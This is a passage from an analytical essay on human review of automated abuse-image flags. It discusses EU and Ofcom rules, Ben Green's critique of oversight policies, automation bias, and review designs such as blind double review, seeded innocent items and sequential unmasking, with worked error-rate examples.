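These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The date makes little difference to companies' content review, because it isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which covers areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing. An exact hash lookup probably isn't an AI system under the Act, because it applies a fixed rule and infers nothing. A classifier is an AI system, but that alone doesn't make it high-risk.

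Police tools might be treated differently, because the list includes AI that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence. That could arguably cover a program that helps an officer decide whether a reported picture shows abuse. A company that voluntarily scans its own service isn't acting for the police in this sense. Oddly, the parent would therefore get stronger protection against a program that screens job applications than against one that can send their name to the authorities.

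### Ofcom's "appropriate proportion"

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, has written the most practical of these rules, though for a different kind of image. Its *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) covers intimate images shared without the consent of the person shown. Ofcom published the draft on 18 May and will finalise it when it amends its codes of practice. Services that use hash matching to find such images should have moderators review an "appropriate proportion" of the matches, though Ofcom sets no minimum.

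Companies should review more matches when they have less confidence in the technology, for instance because they have set a perceptual hash to catch as many copies as possible or because nobody has verified the entries on the list. They should also consider what the user could lose through a mistake, such as access to the service or income, and how quickly they could undo it. Ofcom accepts review of a lower proportion of matches if the company has good reason to trust them and waiting for a reviewer would leave the image online, prolonging the harm to the person in it.

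Choosing the right matches to review can protect far more people than reviewing a random share. Suppose software produces 1,000 flags, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers wrongly confirm 20% of the innocent pictures they see. If the company reviews 200 flags at random, its reviewers will see about 20 wrong flags and clear 16. If 200 of the flags come from unverified entries, and 80 of those are wrong, reviewing those 200 instead clears 64, which spares four times as many people for the same amount of work.

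Ofcom separates moderation from quality assurance, which other rules treat as one job. A moderator decides about a particular picture, for example after the first match with an unverified hash. In quality assurance, staff recheck a sample of matches and decisions, including other moderators' decisions, to check how well the whole system works. Quality assurance won't help most wrongly flagged users, since few of them will be in the sample, but it can reveal a faulty hash list that would otherwise harm many more.

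Quality assurance works only if checkers can find mistakes, but the guidance does not mention automation bias or blind review, and it does not prevent checkers from seeing the earlier verdicts. Ofcom also writes that reviewers can make better decisions when they understand how and why the technology produced its output. That is plausible for a company diagnosing a fault, but *Human-AI Complementarity* found that showing people a model's reasoning can make them worse at catching its mistakes.

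A moderator can see whether an image is intimate, but can't tell from the image whether the person in it agreed to its publication. If somebody maliciously adds the hash of a performer's legal, paid-for picture to a list, even a reviewer who hasn't been told about the match may confirm that the picture is intimate and remove it. The performer therefore needs a way to prove consent.

### Can a rule about oversight make things worse?

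Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and policy, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such rules can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies on algorithms in government and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that because the policies offer a safeguard that doesn't work, they make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and to blame front-line staff when something goes wrong.

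The evidence on reviewers only partly supports the first claim. Passport officers checked a computer's matches no better than untrained people, but fingerprint examiners caught nearly all of their colleagues' wrong identifications, and human review exposed Amazon's wrong reports. Reviewers seem able to catch gross errors and many clerical ones, so Green is too pessimistic about those. But Green is right about the pictures that matter most to innocent families, such as a child in the bath or a young-looking adult, because reviewers are much less dependable at judging them.

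His second claim fits the EU's interim rules rather well. Lawmakers allowed companies to run classifiers over private messages only if a person confirms each new finding before it is reported. They didn't ask for evidence that reviewers can judge these findings correctly. His point about blame also fits Meta, which attributed the Colombian cartoon's listing to a human reviewer.

Whether the rule does more harm than good depends on how much extra scanning it makes acceptable. Suppose that without any promise of human review, lawmakers would permit only scanning that wrongly flags $F$ people, and all of them would be reported. With the promise, they permit scanning that wrongly flags $k$ times as many, and reviewers wrongly confirm a share $w$ of these. The number of innocent people reported is then $kwF$, which is larger than $F$ whenever:

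$$k > \frac{1}{w}$$

If reviewers wrongly confirm 20% of innocent pictures, the rule increases harm to innocent users once it causes more than five times as many wrongful flags, or fifty times as many if they wrongly confirm 2%. Moving from exact hashes to classifiers could plausibly increase wrongful flags more than fivefold. This calculation also leaves out the loss of privacy for people whom reviewers clear after seeing their private pictures.

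The best reply to Green is that companies might scan whether or not lawmakers approve. Meister reports that several large companies kept scanning after the EU's interim rules lapsed in April 2026. If they would scan the same amount either way, $k$ is 1, and even a mediocre reviewer is better than none, because one who wrongly confirms 20% of innocent pictures still spares the other 80%. During the lapse, users faced much the same scanning without the interim rules' guarantee that a person would confirm new findings. But the companies probably expected the law to return, so those few months are weak evidence of what they would do under a lasting ban.

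Green accepts a human role in these decisions, but he wants agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate, and that the planned human oversight works, before the public approves its use. The interim rules already provide an opportunity to check this. Companies must assess the privacy risks of each scanning technology and consult a data protection authority before using it, unless an authority has already cleared the tool. As part of that assessment, the authority could ask them to test their reviewers on innocent pictures presented as if the software had flagged them.

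## Which review designs keep the flag from deciding the outcome?

A company can change what its reviewers know, when they learn it, what else is in their queue and how many of them look at each picture. Most of the evidence about such changes comes from studies of X-rays, fingerprints and online volunteers. The Dutch police experiment tested one of these changes on people who review abuse images every day, but it provided no way to count their mistakes.

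### Answering before seeing the flag

The easiest change is to make reviewers record an answer before they see the software's result. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist looked for 33 possible findings in 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the software's results from the start. The other eight answered first, then saw the results and could change their answers.

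| | Saw verdicts from the start | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted findings that the software flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accepted findings just above the software's cut-off | 48% | 40% |
| Accepted findings just below the cut-off | 20% | 25% |
| Accepted absent findings when the software was wrong (clearest types of finding only) | 41% | 36% |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 90% |

The software flagged a finding when its confidence score reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the flags accepted findings just above that threshold far more often than findings just below it, even though the scores were almost the same. The flags seem to explain about 13 percentage points of this gap, because the other half or so remained among radiologists who answered before seeing the flags and rarely changed their answers.

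For an innocent user, the row about the software's mistakes matters most. The drop from 41% to 36% is encouraging, but it is no larger than its standard error and could be chance. Answering first had little effect on overall accuracy, and both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. Answering first reduced agreement with the flags mainly on findings that radiologists often dispute. If reviewers of abuse images behave similarly, it would help most with ambiguous pictures, such as a child in the bath.

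The radiologists changed only about 5% of their initial answers that conflicted with the software's. So a reviewer who clears the paddling-pool photograph before learning of the flag will probably stand by that decision. But a reviewer who wrongly clears a harmless-looking picture from a known abuse series may be just as unlikely to change the decision.

Psychologists call methods that interrupt automatic agreement "cognitive forcing". Software can require a person's own answer before showing its advice, delay the advice, or give it only on request. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that such methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. People liked them less, and the methods helped people who enjoy thinking hard the most. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing methods failed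 to reduce the influence of an AI's recommendations.

A pause can also help after the advice appears. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), when people's trust in the software exceeded 8 out of 10, it made them wait ten seconds before deciding. They relied less on wrong advice and made more accurate decisions. Ten seconds on each of 1,000 flags would add almost three hours of work, so a company might use the pause only for reviewers who have just confirmed a long run of flags.

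### Putting the evidence in order

Forensic scientists have developed a fuller version of this idea, called linear sequential unmasking. Examiners study the evidence from the crime first and learn about the suspect later. Stewart and Kukucka cite an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

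According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI Laboratory moved towards a linear approach partly because of the Inspector General's findings about circular reasoning in the Mayfield case. This approach would have required the first examiner to analyse the crime-scene print fully before seeing Mayfield's. It wouldn't by itself have stopped the later examiners from learning the first examiner's conclusion, so a laboratory also has to hide earlier verdicts from later examiners.

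*Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded method that ranks information by how biasing, objective and relevant it is. A handwriting expert, for example, studies the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting. A content reviewer usually has only one picture, so the flag plays the part of the suspect. A company could adapt the method like this:

| Step | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer records |
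|---|---|---|
| 1 | The picture alone | What it shows and how old each person looks |
| 2 | Why the picture may exist, such as a doctor's request | A verdict and how certain it is |
| 3 | The kind of flag and the reason for any list entry | A final verdict, with a reason for any change |
| Never | Colleagues' votes, severity scores, past violations | Nothing |

The reviewer shouldn't give a verdict at step 1, because reviewers may stick to their first verdict, as the radiologists did. Someone who had already called Mark's photographs of his son illegal might not have changed that answer after seeing the clinic's request. Writing a description first records what is in the picture without committing the reviewer to a conclusion. The order of the evidence wouldn't matter to someone who applied Bayes' rule perfectly, since multiplying the odds in a different order gives the same answer.

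This order can also resolve the conflict between explaining a flag and hiding it. The EU's AI Act and Ofcom's draft guidance both favour reviewers who understand what the technology did, but explanations can lead reviewers to accept its mistakes. At step 3 the reviewer gets the explanation in time to use it, but after the company already has a verdict made without it. If the list entry records that an analyst recognised a known series, the reviewer can check that claim, whereas a bare statement that the picture matched would give them nothing to check.

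Keeping both verdicts also shows how much the flag influences reviewers. Suppose reviewers clear 120 of 1,000 pictures at step 2, then change 30 of those verdicts to "illegal" at step 3. The company could send those 30 pictures to a colleague who doesn't know about the change, without paying for a second look at the other 970. Some of the 30 changes would be correct and based on new information, so the company shouldn't count them all as errors.

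*Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a mathematical model by Bill Thompson in which irrelevant information can greatly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person by lowering an examiner's threshold for declaring a match. This partly answers critics of withholding information in forensic laboratories, who argue that context makes decisions more accurate. A user's past violations could lower a content reviewer's threshold in the same way. Reviewers should still see a doctor's request, because it bears directly on why the picture exists.

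The case for never showing reviewers a bare score or vote is stronger. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and online participants on decisions about teaching. When the AI was wrong, people who saw no suggestion made fewer mistakes than those who saw one, whether it was a label alone, a label with reasoning or a label with highlighting. Tutors who saw only a wrong label made the wrong decision 66% of the time, and online participants did so about 76% of the time.

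### Innocent pictures in the queue

When reviewers see only flagged items, an item's presence in the queue is itself a clue that it is a match. A company can weaken that clue by seeding the queue with pictures it knows to be innocent, which also lets it measure how often reviewers wrongly confirm a flag. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, though that test reveals missed weapons rather than wrongful confirmations.

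Suppose software produces 1,000 flags a week, 100 of them wrong, and the company adds 200 innocent pictures that look like any other flagged item. Innocent pictures then make up 300 of 1,200, or 25% of the queue instead of 10%. If reviewers wrongly confirm 20% of innocent pictures, they will confirm about 40 of the 200 seeds. The margin of error, at 95% confidence, is:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{200}} \approx 0.055$$

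One week's estimate will therefore usually fall between 14.5% and 25.5%. Four weeks of seeding would halve the margin if the reviewers' behaviour stayed the same.

The seeds might also change reviewers' behaviour, because people are less ready to confirm when fewer of the items they see are illegal. If innocent pictures made up 25% of the queue, the reviewer with $d' = 3$ who tries to make as few mistakes as possible would confirm about 13 of the 100 wrongful flags instead of 22, but would also miss about 28 of the 900 illegal pictures instead of 12. The measured error rate would then apply only while the seeding continued. A company that tested its reviewers for a month and stopped might publish an error rate much lower than its normal one.

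Seeding the review queue with easy images would make reviewers look more accurate than they are. Suppose reviewers wrongly confirm 2% of holiday photos of clothed people, but 20% of the images that the software flags by mistake. A company that used holiday photos as seeds would conclude that 2 of every 100 wrongly flagged users face a report, when the true number is 20. Adding thousands more holiday photos would make the 2% estimate more precise without bringing it any closer to 20%.

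Harder seeds are difficult to find. Pictures that reviewers have previously cleared are an obvious source, but a biased one, because they exclude the innocent pictures that reviewers wrongly confirmed. Documented family or medical pictures would avoid this bias, but few parents may agree to a company using them, and using them without asking would be another intrusion.

The seeds also need believable account details, or reviewers will learn to spot them. If a reviewer confirms a seed, the software must keep it from being reported to NCMEC or added to a hash list.

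### Two reviewers who cannot see each other's answers

Blind double review sends the same picture to two people and hides each one's verdict from the other. Its value depends on what happens when they disagree. In this example, each reviewer wrongly confirms 20 of the 100 innocent pictures and misses 14 of the 900 illegal ones, and their errors are independent:

| Rule | Innocent pictures confirmed, of 100 | Illegal pictures missed, of 900 | Looks needed |
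|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20 | 14 | 1,000 |
| Both must confirm | 4 | 28 | 2,000 |
| A third reviewer breaks ties | 10 | About 1 | About 2,060 |

Requiring both reviewers to confirm a match protects innocent users best, but it doubles the number of illegal pictures missed. Having a third reviewer settle disagreements catches nearly all the illegal pictures and still halves wrongful confirmations.

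Real reviewers make some of the same mistakes. Suppose 10 of the 100 innocent pictures closely resemble abuse, and each reviewer wrongly confirms those 90% of the time and the other 90 about 12% of the time. Each reviewer still confirms 20 pictures on average, but both would confirm the same picture in about 9 cases instead of 4. Fingerprint examiners did better in the test where no two made the same wrong identification. No one knows how often two blind reviewers of abuse images would make the same mistake.

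To save work, a company might send only confirmed pictures to the second reviewer. That would make the review much less blind, because anyone who knew the procedure could infer the first verdict. The second queue would also contain only about 20 innocent pictures out of 906. A reviewer with $d' = 3$ who minimised mistakes would confirm about 41% of the innocent ones, compared with 22% in the original queue. Adding 200 innocent seeds to the second queue would lower that share to about 15%.

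One of the hash databases in the Dutch study already hides earlier votes, but ROOST's Coop tool would need to be changed before it could send the same job to two people.

### Appeals and wrong list entries

A person hearing an appeal normally starts with the company's accusation. A better procedure would have the reviewer look at the picture first, then any documents from a doctor or the police, then the user's explanation, and record a verdict before seeing the company's original verdict. Documents would come before the explanation because a message from a clinic is easier to check than a user's claim that the picture was for a doctor, which a guilty user could also make.

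This idea comes from forensic science, but an appeal can't be fully blind because the reviewer knows that the company has already acted. Telling reviewers that the earlier decision was probably wrong would introduce a different bias. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites an experiment in which fingerprint examiners were shown prints they had once declared a match, this time in a context suggesting that the match was a mistake. They tended to change their answer to no match or to say they couldn't decide. A company could instead mix real appeals with test cases, some innocent and some not, so that reviewers who simply upheld or reversed everything would make errors it could detect.

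If the appeal succeeds, the company should find out why before correcting anything else. Google restored Watkins's account but still considered her son's video forbidden, and a decision like that is no reason to remove a video from a hash list. If the appeal reviewer instead finds that the picture isn't forbidden, the list entry is probably wrong.

In that case, the company should immediately stop acting automatically on the entry. It could still detect matches and send them to a person, so that an offender who won an appeal by lying couldn't hide real abuse material from the software. Reviewers who don't know the entry is disputed should then judge the picture again, mixed in with unchallenged ones. If they clear it, the company should remove the entry, restore other users' accounts, and tell NCMEC, the police and every organisation that shares the list.

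Acting on one successful appeal is particularly important for private photographs, because there may never be a second appeal. But a quick response also reduces the harm from a wrong entry for a widely shared picture. If an entry causes 10 wrongful matches a week and the first successful appeal comes after three weeks, suspending the entry then would limit the harm to about 30 people, compared with 520 if it stayed in place for a year. Meta's circuit breaker is a slower version of this design.

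### How much more abuse must reviewers see?

Extra checks protect innocent users partly at the reviewers' expense. For the same 1,000 flags, 900 of them correct, the costs and evidence differ greatly between designs:

| Design | Extra looks | Extra looks at illegal images | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer before seeing the flag | None | None | Dog X-rays and other decisions outside content review |
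| Hide earlier votes | None | None | Two Dutch police reviewers, though nobody could measure errors |
| Add 200 innocent pictures | 200 | None | Borrowed from airport screening |
| Two blind reviewers | 1,000 | 900 | In use for some hash lists; error data from fingerprints |
| Hear the explanation first on appeal | None | None | Borrowed from forensic science |
| Recheck the list after an appeal | A few per disputed entry | Few | In use at Meta for some lists |

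A company should therefore start with the designs that need no extra looks and save blind double review for the pictures where a mistake is most likely or most harmful. Seeding the queue with harmless pictures adds work but not exposure to abuse, and those pictures might even give reviewers a short rest. In *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions during Video Content Moderation Tasks* (2024), Lee, Seo and colleagues showed 280 online workers videos of car crashes and found no significant rise in negative emotions when pleasant videos came between the crashes. But seeded pictures that look like flagged ones and demand a careful decision may be much less restful.

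Companies can also blur the images reviewers see. Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, had online workers sort images into sex and nudity, gore, and safe pictures. A medium blur that the workers couldn't remove cut accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and a strong one by 27. A strong blur that cleared wherever they moved the mouse left accuracy unchanged and didn't slow them down. Of the workers who used this blur, 18% said they would feel emotionally drained by such a job, compared with 40% of those who saw unblurred images.

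This supports Coop's practice of blurring images until the reviewer hovers over them, but each worker judged only nine images, and the researchers had removed the ambiguous ones. The study therefore provides little evidence about images of a child in the bath or a young-looking adult, where the reviewer may need to see teeth and skin to judge age.

Google's Karunakaran and Ramakrishan ran the only test on a live review queue, described in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*. Das and colleagues report that greyscale improved the reviewers' mood and still let them catch the most violent and extreme images. Blurring irritated the reviewers, even though they, like the online workers, could remove it by hovering. Blurring that online workers tolerate for nine images may become annoying over a whole shift.

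Testing whether reviewers catch the most extreme images is also a poor way to measure how well a design protects innocent users, whose pictures are rarely extreme. Showing reviewers images in greyscale could hurt a parent in Mark's position by hiding the redness that Google's reviewers look for.

Stronger filters have similar problems. In Lee's experiment, negative emotions rose significantly with both blurring and greyscale, but not when software made the videos look like cartoons. This doesn't show that cartoons work better than blurring, and people who tried both in a smaller study associated each with lower accuracy. *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023) tested a filter that made images look like paintings. With the filter on, 20 of the 107 participants could not describe the picture, and a reviewer who can't do that shouldn't be deciding whether to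 report anyone.

Review tools can rewrite offensive text in comments before moderators read it. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave 80 people 100 Korean comments to moderate, half of them hate speech. One group saw the originals. Others saw versions that hid the target, softened the offensive words, or did both and let people click to see the original. None of the changes significantly improved mood or reduced fatigue. Softening the words raised the average moderation time from 18 minutes to 26.

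Accuracy stayed between 75% and 80% in all four groups, but innocent users may have fared worse in some groups than in others. People who saw the original comments deleted 62% of the hateful ones, while those who had to click to reveal the originals deleted 71%. Since both groups were right 79% of the time overall, the second group must have deleted more harmless comments, about 13% compared with 4%. With only 20 people in each group, the difference may be due to chance. Even so, a company testing a filter on its reviewers needs to count wrongful confirmations separately, which it could do by adding items known to be innocent to the queue.
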